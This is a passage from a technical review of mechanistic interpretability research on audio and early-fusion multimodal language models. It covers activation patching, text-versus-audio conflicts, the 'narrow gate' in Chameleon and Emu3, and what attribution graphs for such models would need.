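Chen, Huang and Lee also patched one text token at a time. The last token had the highest recovery rate in every model, and they describe it as a bottleneck where the model retrieves relevant information from the audio. This result is partly inevitable because the model computes its answer from the last token, so copying that token's state from a late enough layer must restore the answer whatever route the information took. The smaller effects in the middle layers are more informative. In the Qwen models, for instance, patching the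 tokens that listed the possible animals also recovered part of the answer, so some information about the sound seems to pass through the words of the question.

*AudioLens* (2025) decoded the hidden states of three audio models into words and found that the models rely heavily on querying the audio directly, and less on gathering information at the words that mention the attribute. Both routes depend heavily on attention, so a graph with frozen attention would leave out an important part of the process.

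Once "Dallas" has arrived, the model still has to recall that Dallas is in Texas. Modica and colleagues tested whether SpiritLM recalls facts from speech as it does from text. They took prompts such as "The capital of Italy is", made spoken versions with a speech synthesiser, and kept those that the model completed correctly. They added noise to the tokens of the subject ("Italy"), restored the activations of one component at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

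$$IE = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}.$$

With typed prompts, the effects closely resembled those in the original text model. They were strong at the subject's tokens, especially in the MLPs, and at the last token in the upper layers. With spoken prompts, they were much weaker and more diffuse, although some effect remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over.

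The method could make the speech effects look weaker than they are. A spoken subject covers many tokens, so restoring one token of our spoken "Dallas" would leave the other 12 noisy, whereas restoring a one-token typed "Dallas" would repair the whole word. The measure also isn't scaled, so if the model gave its answer a lower probability when the prompt was spoken, every effect would shrink even if the mechanism were the same. Restoring all the tokens of a word together and reporting a recovery rate, as Chen, Huang and Lee did, would remove both problems. Modica and colleagues say that noise or the mapping between speech and text tokens could explain the weaker speech effects.

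### When the text contradicts the sound

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) introduced ALME, a benchmark in which a written transcript contradicts a recording. The four models it tested answered 77–97% of the questions correctly from the audio alone but often followed the transcript when the two disagreed. The effect of further training on such conflicts depended on which part of the model was trained. Training the layer that connects the encoder to the language model raised text dominance by 26.5%, while adjusting the language model itself lowered it by 23.9%. This suggests that the models extract enough information from the audio and that the problem lies in how they use it.

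Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, tested that explanation on five models and four tasks. In one example, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds and a written description states that the sound is not constant. The researchers asked the same question with and without the description. If $y_a$ is the answer that fits the audio, $y_t$ the one that fits the text, and $s$ the model's log-probability score, the two margins are

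$$M_A = s_A(y_a) - s_A(y_t), \qquad M_J = s_J(y_a) - s_J(y_t),$$

with $A$ for audio alone and $J$ for audio and text jointly. A case counts as a flip if $M_A$ is positive and $M_J$ negative.

On average, 64.1% of the conflict cases flipped. Accuracy was 97.9% when the text agreed with the audio, 18.0% when it didn't, and 76.6% once the researchers removed the misleading text. So in most conflicts the models could have answered correctly from the audio. In emotion recognition, however, they were right only 48.9% of the time even without the misleading text, so many of their errors there may come from failing to interpret the audio correctly.

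Gao and colleagues then looked for where the decision changes. They took cases that the model got right without the text and wrong with it, and copied activations from the run without the text into the run with it. Copying the state of the last prompt token restored the right answer in 81% of cases, but copying the states of the audio tokens never restored it.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recording comes before the description in the paper's example prompt. The audio tokens therefore have the same activations in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. A separate test on Qwen2-Audio is more useful. A probe could read the audio's answer from the model's late layers about 89% of the time in both runs, but a probe trained on one run failed on the other. The model seems to still encode the answer despite the conflict, but in a form it no longer uses.

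Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, searched Qwen2-Audio and another model, Ultravox, for the components involved. They adapted the method Nikankin and colleagues had used on images. Each example had two versions that differed in one detail, such as "closed stations" and "open stations". The researchers found one circuit for the typed sentences and one for the spoken ones.

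In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits shared almost nothing at the positions that held the sentence, but in Ultravox they shared more than 40% there, so the early separation depends on the model. In both models, the circuits overlapped by 54–68% at the question and 66–89% at the last token, on a scale where random circuits score 0. Nikankin and colleagues had found much less overlap for images, most likely because a picture has less in common with a list of objects than a spoken sentence has with its typed version, which contains the same words. The audio results are encouraging for the Dallas case, since typed and spoken prompts may share much of the later circuit.

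Next, Cho and colleagues made the two sources conflict and disabled one circuit at a time. The figures show how often each model followed the audio when the sources conflicted on an adjective.

| Model | Nothing disabled | Text circuit disabled | Audio circuit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33% | 82% | 13% |
| Ultravox | 37% | 92% | 4% |

They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio, but the experiment doesn't distinguish suppression from the text simply adding more to the score of a different answer. Suppose the recording adds 3 to the score of "open" and the transcript adds 4 to the score of "closed". The model outputs "closed", and disabling the text circuit changes the output to "open", even though nothing weakened the audio's contribution.

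An attribution graph could distinguish suppression from outvoting. Suppression would appear as a negative edge from a text feature to a feature that the audio activated. Outvoting would appear as two positive paths to two different answers, with the text's path stronger. The transcript could also draw attention away from the recording, in which case the graph would show only a weaker contribution from the audio.

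The order of the text and the recording can also affect which one a model follows when they conflict. Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of conflicts when the text came after the recording, but in only about half when it came before. Ultravox favoured the text in either order. Anyone graphing such a conflict should therefore also graph it with the order reversed.

Cho and colleagues partly corrected the bias by copying the audio tokens' late-layer activations into earlier layers, a method that had also helped image models. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox.

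Glazer and colleagues looked at attention heads instead. For each of Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 heads, they measured how strongly the last prompt token attended to the audio, and picked the 20 heads whose attention to the audio best predicted whether the model answered correctly. They then ran each question with the recording and with silence, took the difference between the two runs at the layers containing those heads, and added it to the model's final state. Accuracy on MMAU, a multiple-choice test of speech, sounds and music, rose from 49.2% to 57.3%. Using random heads in the same procedure raised accuracy by only about 2 points.

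This comparison is better evidence about layers than about heads, because the heads were used only to choose the layers. All but one of the chosen layers lie between 18 and 26, the region where Chen, Huang and Lee saw audio information reach the text in Qwen2-Audio, while the random heads could come from any layer. Random heads from the same layers would have been the right control, as Kadir and Sonntag's work on images showed.

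Text can also mislead a model without contradicting the recording. *Mechanistic Insights into Audio-Language Models for Impaired Speech* studied Google's Gemma-4-E2B on dysarthric speech, which is hard to understand because the speaker has trouble controlling the muscles used to speak. The model sometimes transcribed this speech worse when the prompt described the speaker's condition. Replacing the last input token's state at a middle layer with the state from a run without the description closed 57–60% of the gap in word error rate between the two runs.

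The study then split that state into two parts. About 27 of its coordinates were enough to identify which prompt the model had received with 99.8% accuracy, but copying only those closed 1–10% of the gap. Copying the other 1,500 or so closed 40–59%. The coordinates that make the prompt easiest to identify are therefore mostly not the ones that cause the errors, and the same could be true of the most recognisable features in a graph.

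### When a picture competes with the sound

A similar conflict can arise between sight and sound in models that process video. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They used 500 videos and replaced the soundtrack in half of them. One of the altered videos shows a helicopter flying over a city, but the soundtrack has a baby crying and a child talking. When asked about the audio, the model described the "clear and distinct" sound of a helicopter.

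The model's descriptions of the sound scored 60% for accuracy with the original soundtracks and 23% with the replaced ones. Yet when the researchers decoded the audio tokens into vocabulary entries, the last five layers often yielded fitting words, such as "horse" or the Chinese word for "keyboard". These words covered 61.4% of the sounds, as scored by a language model. Selvakumar and colleagues take the gap between 61.4% and 23% as the amount of sound information that the model encodes but leaves out of its descriptions. The true amount is probably smaller, since a long list of decoded words has many more chances to include the right sound than one short description.

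The attention experiment is the stronger evidence. Blocking attention from the generated words to the video in the last layers improved the descriptions of replaced soundtracks by about half, while blocking attention to the audio instead made them up to 50% worse. So the late layers had access to information about the sound, but the visual input kept the model from using it.

They suspect that the bias comes from training. Of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, 66% were also the first choice of Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that received the video but not the audio. But Qwen2.5-VL also received the text that Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. Any language model can guess the next word after "the sound of a helicopter flying over a", so the 66% overstates how much of the description came from the picture.

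### What an audio attribution graph would need

The main thing missing is a set of transcoders trained on the MLPs of an audio language model, since the SAEs for Qwen2-Audio and CosyVoice3 cover only the residual stream. At 25 tokens a second, 600 hours of sound would give about 54 million tokens, roughly as many as Yang and colleagues had from images. A few thousand hours would match the larger training sets.

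The content of the audio matters at least as much as the number of hours. To test whether the spoken word "Dallas" uses the same features as the typed word, researchers need recordings with matching transcripts, and they have to present the two in separate prompts. The collection should also include many speakers saying the same sentences, so that researchers can learn which features represent the voice, as well as some music and background noise.

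The graph would be a manageable size. With 48 active features per token in each of Qwen2-Audio's 32 layers, our recording's 250 audio tokens would have 384,000 active features and 8,000 error nodes, slightly fewer than a picture has in Gemma 3. A limit of 7,500 features would again keep only about 2% of them. Faisal and colleagues allowed 250 active features per token in each layer, which would give the recording 2 million.

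The analyst then has to match each node to a time in the recording. Token $k$ covers the interval from $0.04k$ to $0.04(k+1)$ seconds, so a feature on token 137 corresponds to 5.48 to 5.52 seconds. Forced alignment, which matches a transcript to a recording, can connect that interval to a word. Modica and colleagues used it to find the speech tokens for each text token. If a word spans tokens 130 to 142, the analyst could then add up a feature's influence over those tokens before pruning.

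Like the square behind an image token, the interval is only a first guess about what the feature responds to. A shift test would work here too. If the analyst adds 40 milliseconds of silence at the start of the audio, a feature that responds to the word should activate on token 138 instead of token 137.

For labelling, the one-second clips that Koriagin and colleagues used are a reasonable compromise between a single token and the whole recording. The clip for token 137 would run from 5.0 to 6.0 seconds and contain all of "Dallas", but probably also parts of the words around it. Only comparing many clips could show whether the feature responds to the city, the vowel or the speaker. The labelling model must also be able to distinguish these. In AudioSAE, a captioning model trained mainly on music and sounds described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

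Separating the words from the voice is harder, because every spoken word comes in some voice. Cho and colleagues studied only the words, but there is evidence that models have components for the voice. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found neurons in three models whose removal damaged recognition of one emotion and left the others largely intact. Koriagin and colleagues could detect laughter, emotion and accent almost perfectly from CosyVoice3's activations by layer 8. However, their emotional, accented and laughing clips came from different collections than the neutral ones, so their probes may partly have learned to recognise recording conditions.

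The cleanest approach is to vary the two independently. Suppose two speakers each record the sentence once with "Dallas" and once with "Oakland", and a feature has these invented activations:

| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "Oakland" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Changing the word changes the average activation by 3.6, while changing the speaker changes it by only 0.2, so this feature responds mainly to the word. A feature for the first speaker's voice would show the opposite pattern. Speech synthesisers could easily produce thousands of such sets, but researchers would have to confirm the result with natural recordings, because a feature could respond to quirks that synthetic voices may share.

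With features sorted in this way, researchers could repeat the best-known test of circuit tracing on audio. They would turn down the "Dallas" word features on tokens 130 to 142 and turn up the "Oakland" word features from the same speaker's other recording. The model's answer should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but its answer to a question about how the speaker sounds should stay the same. Changing only the voice features should change the answer about how the speaker sounds and leave "Austin" as it was.

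## Models without separate encoders, or trained on all modalities from the start

Every published attribution graph of a picture in Gemma 3 starts at the adapter's output and omits the encoder's computation. In June 2026, Google released Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder and feeds pixels and sound waves almost directly into the language model. A graph of this model could run from the pixels of a sixth finger to the answer "5". Google chose the design to reduce latency and memory use, according to *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published transcoders or an attribution graph for this or any other early-fusion language model, and even SAEs are rare for them.

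Researchers often call models without separate encoders "native", but they also use the word for models that learned from pictures during pretraining. The first property concerns architecture and the second training, and a model can have one without the other. Chameleon, from Meta, and Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have both, as does Gemma 4 12B, which Google trained from scratch on text, images and audio. *PACE* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that has no image encoder but builds on Qwen3-1.7B, an already trained text model.

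| Model | How pictures reach the transformer | When it began to learn from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Through CLIP and an adapter | After text training |
| Gemma 3 4B | Through SigLIP and an adapter | During pretraining |
| *PACE*'s 2B model | As patches of pixels | After text training |
| Fuyu-8B (Adept, 2023) | As patches of pixels | Unclear |
| Chameleon and Emu3 | As codes from a fixed list | During pretraining |
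| Gemma 4 12B | As patches of pixels | During pretraining |

Gemma 3 has LLaVA's architecture but not its training history.

Published definitions of these models conflict. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) excludes models assembled from an encoder and an adapter, which would rule out Gemma 3. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) also requires a native model to generate images, which would rule out Gemma 4 12B. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) lists LLaVA as an early-fusion model because its image and text vectors are combined before the transformer. A finding about "native" models may therefore not apply to every model with that label.

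### Pixels and sound waves as input nodes

Gemma 4 12B cuts a picture into patches of 48×48 pixels. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, or 6,912 numbers in total, which a single matrix turns into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The model then adds a learned vector for the patch's column and another for its row, and normalises the result, according to Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*. The matrix has about 26.5 million parameters and the position vectors about 8.6 million. Together they account for the 35 million parameters that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives for the whole step. The encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models has 550 million.

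The audio path is simpler. The software cuts a recording into 40-millisecond chunks, each with 640 samples of the sound wave, and one matrix turns each chunk into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The model adds no position vectors, because audio chunks, like text tokens, form a single sequence.

The audio matrix can preserve everything in a chunk, because it maps 640 numbers into 3,840 dimensions. The image matrix maps a patch's 6,912 dimensions into the same 3,840, so it has to discard at least 3,072. This probably removes little of importance, because neighbouring pixels are usually very similar, but very fine detail could still be lost before the first layer.

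Both paths are linear once the normalisation is frozen, which would help with tracing. Leaving biases aside, the vector for a patch $p$ in column $x$ and row $y$ is $N(Wp + u_x + v_y)$, where $W$ is the matrix, $u_x$ and $v_y$ are the position vectors, and $N$ is the frozen normalisation. The edge from that patch to a feature $t$ would be

$$A_{p\to t} = (W^\top g)\cdot p + g\cdot(u_x + v_y), \qquad g = N^\top J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)},$$

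where $J$ again covers the frozen path to the feature. The first term depends on what the patch contains and the second on where it is. $W^\top g$ has 6,912 entries, one for each colour value in the patch, so an analyst could display it as a small picture of what would excite the feature most through this direct route. For audio, the result would be a short waveform. In Gemma 3, an analyst has to guess from a heat map which pixels mattered.

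Such templates would explain only the simplest features. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, trained linear probes on Gemma 4 12B's audio tokens, using 4,620 recorded sentences. A probe could not recover the pitch of the voice at the input ($R^2 = -0.02$), but at layer 4 it explained 93% of the variation. Pitch depends on how quickly the wave repeats, not on where in its cycle a chunk starts, so no fixed weighting of the samples can measure it. A graph would need good features in the first four layers to show how the model computes pitch.

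### Codes as inputs and outputs

Chameleon turns a 512×512 image into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192. Each code has its own learned vector, as a word does, so an analyst could look up which code an input node in a graph represents. To find out what that code means, the analyst would still have to collect examples of it, as with SpiritLM's speech codes.

Because the list of image codes is fixed, one could also rank all 8,192 codes by the dot product of their vectors with a first-layer feature's encoder vector, which isn't possible with continuous image tokens. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, this would show which codes activate the feature without running the model on any images.

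A separate network, a VQ-GAN, chooses the codes, so some of the visual processing still happens outside the transformer. Each code is one of 8,192 and carries 13 bits, so the whole picture reaches Chameleon as less than 1.7 kilobytes. If the VQ-GAN blurs a sixth finger into the one next to it, a graph of the transformer can't show how the finger was lost.

Chameleon and Emu3 also generate pictures, one code at a time, and each generated code could be the end point of a graph. A researcher could ask why the model drew a red patch where the prompt asked for a white stop sign. Explaining a full picture would take 1,024 graphs. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes for each graph of Gemma 3. At that rate, a full picture would take about two weeks on one GPU, so researchers would have to select a few positions.

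Circuit-tracer's limit of ten output tokens works when the next word is nearly certain, but dozens of image codes might depict almost the same patch of red. The ten most probable codes could then cover only a small part of the probability. A better target would be the total score of a group of codes that look alike when decoded.

### Early layers that do an encoder's work

Without an encoder, the language model's own layers have to turn pixels into objects. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied where this happens in Gemma 4 12B (48 layers) and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small (42 layers). They gave each model the same recording with different text and pictures, then measured how similar the audio tokens stayed. In Gemma 4 12B, the similarity stayed well above 0.9 (1 means no change) until layer 12, then fell steadily. Image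 tokens behaved the same way when the researchers changed the caption.

The similarity measure subtracts the average vector first, so it would miss a change that was the same for every token. A second experiment provides better evidence. For 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording, Harwath and colleagues processed the text, picture and sound in separate runs up to a chosen layer, then combined them for the remaining layers. Accuracy stayed near normal when they combined them at any layer up to 12. When they combined them later, accuracy fell from 40% to the 25% expected from guessing in Gemma 4 12B, and from 44% to about 37% in Inkling-Small. The normal scores are so close to guessing that a loss of two or three points in the early layers could easily have gone unnoticed. Even so, the first quarter of Gemma 4 12B seems to work much like a set of separate encoders that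 share weights.

Harwath and colleagues also found a familiar order in those layers. The audio tokens most resembled a standard frequency analysis of the sound at layer 3, speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9, while information about the meaning of the whole sentence began to grow at layer 10. Rahul and colleagues likewise found that speech sounds were easiest to identify in the early layers, but with a peak at layer 11, where their probe identified 57 kinds of speech sound with an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.04 at the input and 0.13 by layer 24. The two teams used different measures and versions of the model, so the difference between their peaks, at layers 8 and 11, may mean little.

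The results for images are weaker. On ten image recognition and grouping tests, layer 10 of Gemma 4 12B averaged 58%, against 74% for a SigLIP encoder. On identifying pet breeds, it scored 54%, against 93% for SigLIP. Layer 10 was the best of the first 12 layers, but Harwath and colleagues didn't test later ones, so the model may still be identifying an image's contents well after layer 12.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, seem to disagree. They compared three models with encoders, including two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, with three that they call native: EVE, SOLO and SAIL. In the native models, image tokens moved away from their starting vectors in earlier layers, which Zhu and Wu interpret as earlier adaptation between pictures and text. But an image token that starts as little more than raw pixels has to change early for the model to recognise anything,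 whether or not it takes in any text. CLIP's output has already been through that processing. Harwath and colleagues' method tests for mixing directly by changing the text and checking how the image tokens respond, but nobody seems to have applied it to EVE, SOLO or SAIL.

For circuit tracing, the early layers are both the main attraction and the main difficulty. Extending a Gemma 3 graph back to the pixels would add about 5.3 million active features per image, assuming 48 per patch in each layer. At the same density, Gemma 4 12B with 280 image tokens would have about 645,000 active features over the entire path from pixels to answer.

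That density is probably too low for the first 12 layers. The same MLPs have to assemble words from pieces, find edges in images and measure pitch, so one dictionary would need to cover all three. Earlier transcoders for a CLIP encoder allowed 1,024 active features per token. Allowing that many in the first 12 layers would raise Gemma 4 12B's total to about 3.9 million.

Harwath and colleagues trained small audio encoders to imitate the first 12 layers of Gemma 4 12B, which have 2.73 billion parameters. An encoder with 200 million parameters kept most of the performance, although its word error rate rose from 9.6% to 12.0%. Processing audio may therefore use only a small part of those layers' capacity, and a transcoder might need fewer audio features than their size suggests.

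Graphs might also need fewer image tokens. *PACE* removed three-quarters of them in stages after the early layers. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, its own encoder-free model improved slightly, from 69.7 to 70.7, while two other encoder-free models lost 2.6% and 3.7% of their scores and two models with encoders lost 6.3% and 11.9%. All five had larger losses on tests of visual mathematics. The method was built for encoder-free models, which may have given them an advantage, and a graph of the shortened run would explain a slightly different computation from the full run. Still, removing tokens could make the graph much smaller for simple questions.

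### The narrow gate in Chameleon and Emu3

Serra and colleagues examined how information moves from image to text in two natively trained models, Chameleon and Emu3, and compared them with four models built on pretrained language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. Emu3's published versions either generate images or answer questions about them, so they fine-tuned one version to do both.

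In all six models, an end-of-image marker separates the image from the text that follows. The researchers stopped the text from attending to either this marker or all the image tokens before it. The table gives scores for answering questions (VQAv2), writing captions (MS-COCO and Flickr30k) and naming the animal in a photograph (ImageNet).

| Model | Text can't attend to | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
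|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (nothing blocked) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | (nothing blocked) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | (nothing blocked) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
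| | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Chameleon could name an animal just as well when text tokens could not attend to any image token, as long as they could attend to the end-of-image marker, which Serra and colleagues call a "narrow gate". LLaVA-OneVision did worse when text tokens could not attend to image tokens, even if they could still attend to the marker.

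Emu3 depends much less on the marker than Chameleon does. Serra and colleagues describe Emu3's losses from blocking the marker as roughly 50% across tasks, but their own figures range from 16% on VQAv2 to 55% on Flickr30k. They also write that blocking the image tokens does less damage than blocking the marker in both models, which isn't true of Emu3 on VQAv2. Answering questions about details seems to require the image tokens themselves. Chameleon's VQAv2 score also fell when the researchers blocked them, from 0.51 to 0.40.

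To test whether the marker carries the animal's identity, the researchers copied its vector from a run on a photograph of one animal into a run on a photograph of another. At the best layers, Chameleon's output then favored the first animal in about 90% of cases, and Emu3's did in about 75%. The same change had no effect on LLaVA-OneVision. This is a stronger test than blocking, because general damage to the model wouldn't shift its output toward that particular animal.

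The experiments also show that attention alone can mislead researchers about which token carries information about the image. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image token received 66–86% of the text's attention to the image, far more than the marker, yet the vectors at that token carried almost no information about what the image showed.

Serra and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the gate: training to generate both pictures and text, training from scratch, and image codes that represent local detail more than meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three, so the experiments can't show which matters. Janus and VILA-U also generate pictures but have no gate, which suggests that generation alone isn't enough. The architecture doesn't force a gate, because a native model fine-tuned with the marker hidden from the text learned to use other image tokens and recovered most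 of its performance.

### Would a gate make graphs easier to read?

In Chameleon, the part of the graph nearest the answer would probably be simpler, because most of the important edges from image to text would start at one position instead of 1,024. An intervention like Yang and colleagues' swap of Mars for Earth would need to change features only at that position.

Features on the marker would also be easier to label. The marker summarises the whole picture, so an analyst could compare whole pictures instead of searching each one for the right region. Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score would suit these features well for the same reason.

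The complexity would move to the marker. The marker has to collect its information from the image tokens through attention, so the graph would need many edges into that one position and, as usual with frozen attention, wouldn't show why the model selected them. When the question follows the picture, the marker is computed without access to the question and has to summarise everything that might be useful. A transcoder limited to 48 active features per token may be too small to do this for a picture of a crowded street. Error nodes at the marker could then carry a large share of the picture's influence, so it would be worth allowing more active features there.

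Text labels may not carry over to Chameleon's image features. Serra and colleagues found that its image and text vectors were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.1, whereas in LLaVA-OneVision the similarity rose to 0.5. Automatic clustering also separated Chameleon's image and text vectors completely. But both results could come from a large offset common to all image tokens, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison after subtracting each modality's average vector.

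It is also uncertain whether the gate exists in later models. Inkling-Small has something similar. Its image and audio tokens barely change when the other inputs do, but the tokens at the boundaries between text, image and audio change sharply after layer 12. Harwath and colleagues conclude that the model keeps most of its combined information in these boundary tokens. They didn't block attention to the tokens, so it is unknown whether the model's answers depend on them the way Chameleon's answers depend on its marker.

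Gemma 4 12B looks different because its image and audio tokens respond to the other inputs after layer 12. It was trained from scratch and receives low-level image patches, but it outputs only text. If blocking its end-of-image marker had little effect, that would suggest that models develop the gate only if they generate pictures. The experiment needs no transcoders and could start from Serra and colleagues' published code.

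### The nearest traced model generates pictures

The closest existing graphs are the ones *DifFRACT* built for the image generator FLUX. FLUX processes image and text tokens in the same attention layers, so a graph can trace influence from a word in the prompt to a region of the picture. For its case studies, *DifFRACT* used 32 transcoders, one for image tokens and one for text tokens in each of the first 16 blocks. Building a graph took about 40 minutes on an H100.

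FLUX starts from random noise and refines the whole picture in a few steps, four in this case. In the graphs, text's share of the influence for 20 image features fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never did.

*DifFRACT* also found a case of suppression, which the published traces of Gemma 3 leave uncertain. A text feature that fires on "dog" had negative edges to cat features in the image. Suppressing the dog features alone turned the dog into a cat in 1 of 36 pictures, and inverting the text feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36. The intervention strengths differed between conditions, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it shows how researchers can use a graph to distinguish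 a feature that other features suppress from one that nothing activates.

*DifFRACT* shrinks its graphs with a technique that should transfer directly to language models. A graph for an image feature had about 10,000 nodes, largely because the same feature fired at many positions. Summing each feature's contributions over all positions before pruning reduced the graph to about 1,000 nodes, and a separate map kept track of where each feature fired. However, positive and negative contributions from different positions can cancel out in the sum.

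The results are much weaker evidence about whether a language model shares features between pictures and words. A language model predicts the next token from those before it, whereas FLUX revises every part of the picture at each step and receives its text from a separate encoder. The graphs in *DifFRACT* explain why a feature became active at one step, not why the model produced a particular output. In the blocks that *DifFRACT* traced, image and text tokens pass through different MLPs, so they can't share an MLP feature. FLUX has 38 later blocks that process both kinds of token with the same weights, as an early-fusion language model does, but *DifFRACT* has no transcoders for them.

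Some early-fusion language models separate the two kinds of token in a similar way. In MoMa, a design that Meta researchers proposed in 2024 for models like Chameleon, each MLP becomes a set of smaller networks called experts, some reserved for image tokens and the others for text. A learned router picks among the experts reserved for each token's type. Transcoders for such a model would need separate dictionaries for images and text, and a "dog" feature in one could match a "dog" feature in the other only if both wrote to the residual stream in similar directions. A graph would also have to freeze the router's choices, as it does attention, without explaining them.

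Gemma 4 12B is a good candidate for a first graph because it has no such split between modalities. Damianos and colleagues needed about seven GPU hours for each layer of Gemma 3 4B. If that time grows with the width of the vectors, 48 layers would take roughly 500 GPU hours, plus the extra time to run a larger model. Researchers could then trace matching pictures of hands with five and six fingers and find the first layer where the active features differ. If a feature for the extra finger is active by layer 10 but never affects the count, the model represented the finger but didn't use it. If neither the features nor the error nodes differ, the information about the finger was lost in earlier layers, which the graph would include.
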